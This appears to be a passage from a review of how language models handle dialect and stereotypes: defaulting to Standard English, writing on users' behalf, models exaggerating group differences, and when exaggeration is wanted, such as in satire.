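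These results support using unmarked Standard English by default when a model replies as itself. The model then doesn't have to guess who the user is, and speakers of African American English preferred this default in the one experiment that compared it directly with dialect. But some of that preference may come from the stigma attached to the dialect. One participant said the dialect agent sounded as if it didn't "know how to speak proper English". It is reasonable to design a product around such preferences, but that doesn't make Standard English neutral.

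The plain default is harder to defend when a model writes on someone's behalf, because the text appears under that person's name. The experiment with Indian writers shows how a default can replace a person's style with another. The default also doesn't help the customers whom Rufus understood less well. Models can help them without imitating anyone, by understanding a question in dialect and answering it in plain English.

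Letting users choose whether a model replies in their dialect would avoid guessing what they want, but developers would still have to get the model to follow that choice. *Answering in the User's Variety* trained models on examples that rewarded replying in the user's dialect. The replies moved towards the dialect only when there were many such examples, and the models then also used dialect with people who had written in Standard English.

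### Human stereotypes and deliberate exaggeration

People exaggerate group differences too, so a model's errors may add little to what readers already believe. In the test on political parties, the best model overstated the parties' positions only a little more than people did, though the worst models were nearly four times as far off.

Models may also repeat the same exaggeration more consistently than people do. Their answers to open questions resemble one another more than people's answers do, so a reader is less likely to see portrayals that contradict each other. A small team can also produce a great deal of text with a model, as the Zurich researchers did with 33 accounts in four months. None of this proves that a model's caricature changes a reader's beliefs more than a human one. An experiment could test this by showing people both kinds of text and measuring their beliefs afterwards.

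Sometimes people want exaggeration. A satirist may need a yacht owner who talks about nothing but yachts, and an accurate imitation would ruin the joke. Many participants liked queer slang phrases that came from imitations of drag performers, which suggests that people can enjoy a theatrical version of their own group's language.

This defence applies only if someone asked for the exaggeration and the audience can recognise it. Neither was true of the Reddit completions, where the prompt asked the model to match a real person's style. Someone who asks for help finishing a post about rent has no reason to expect a parody of poor people.
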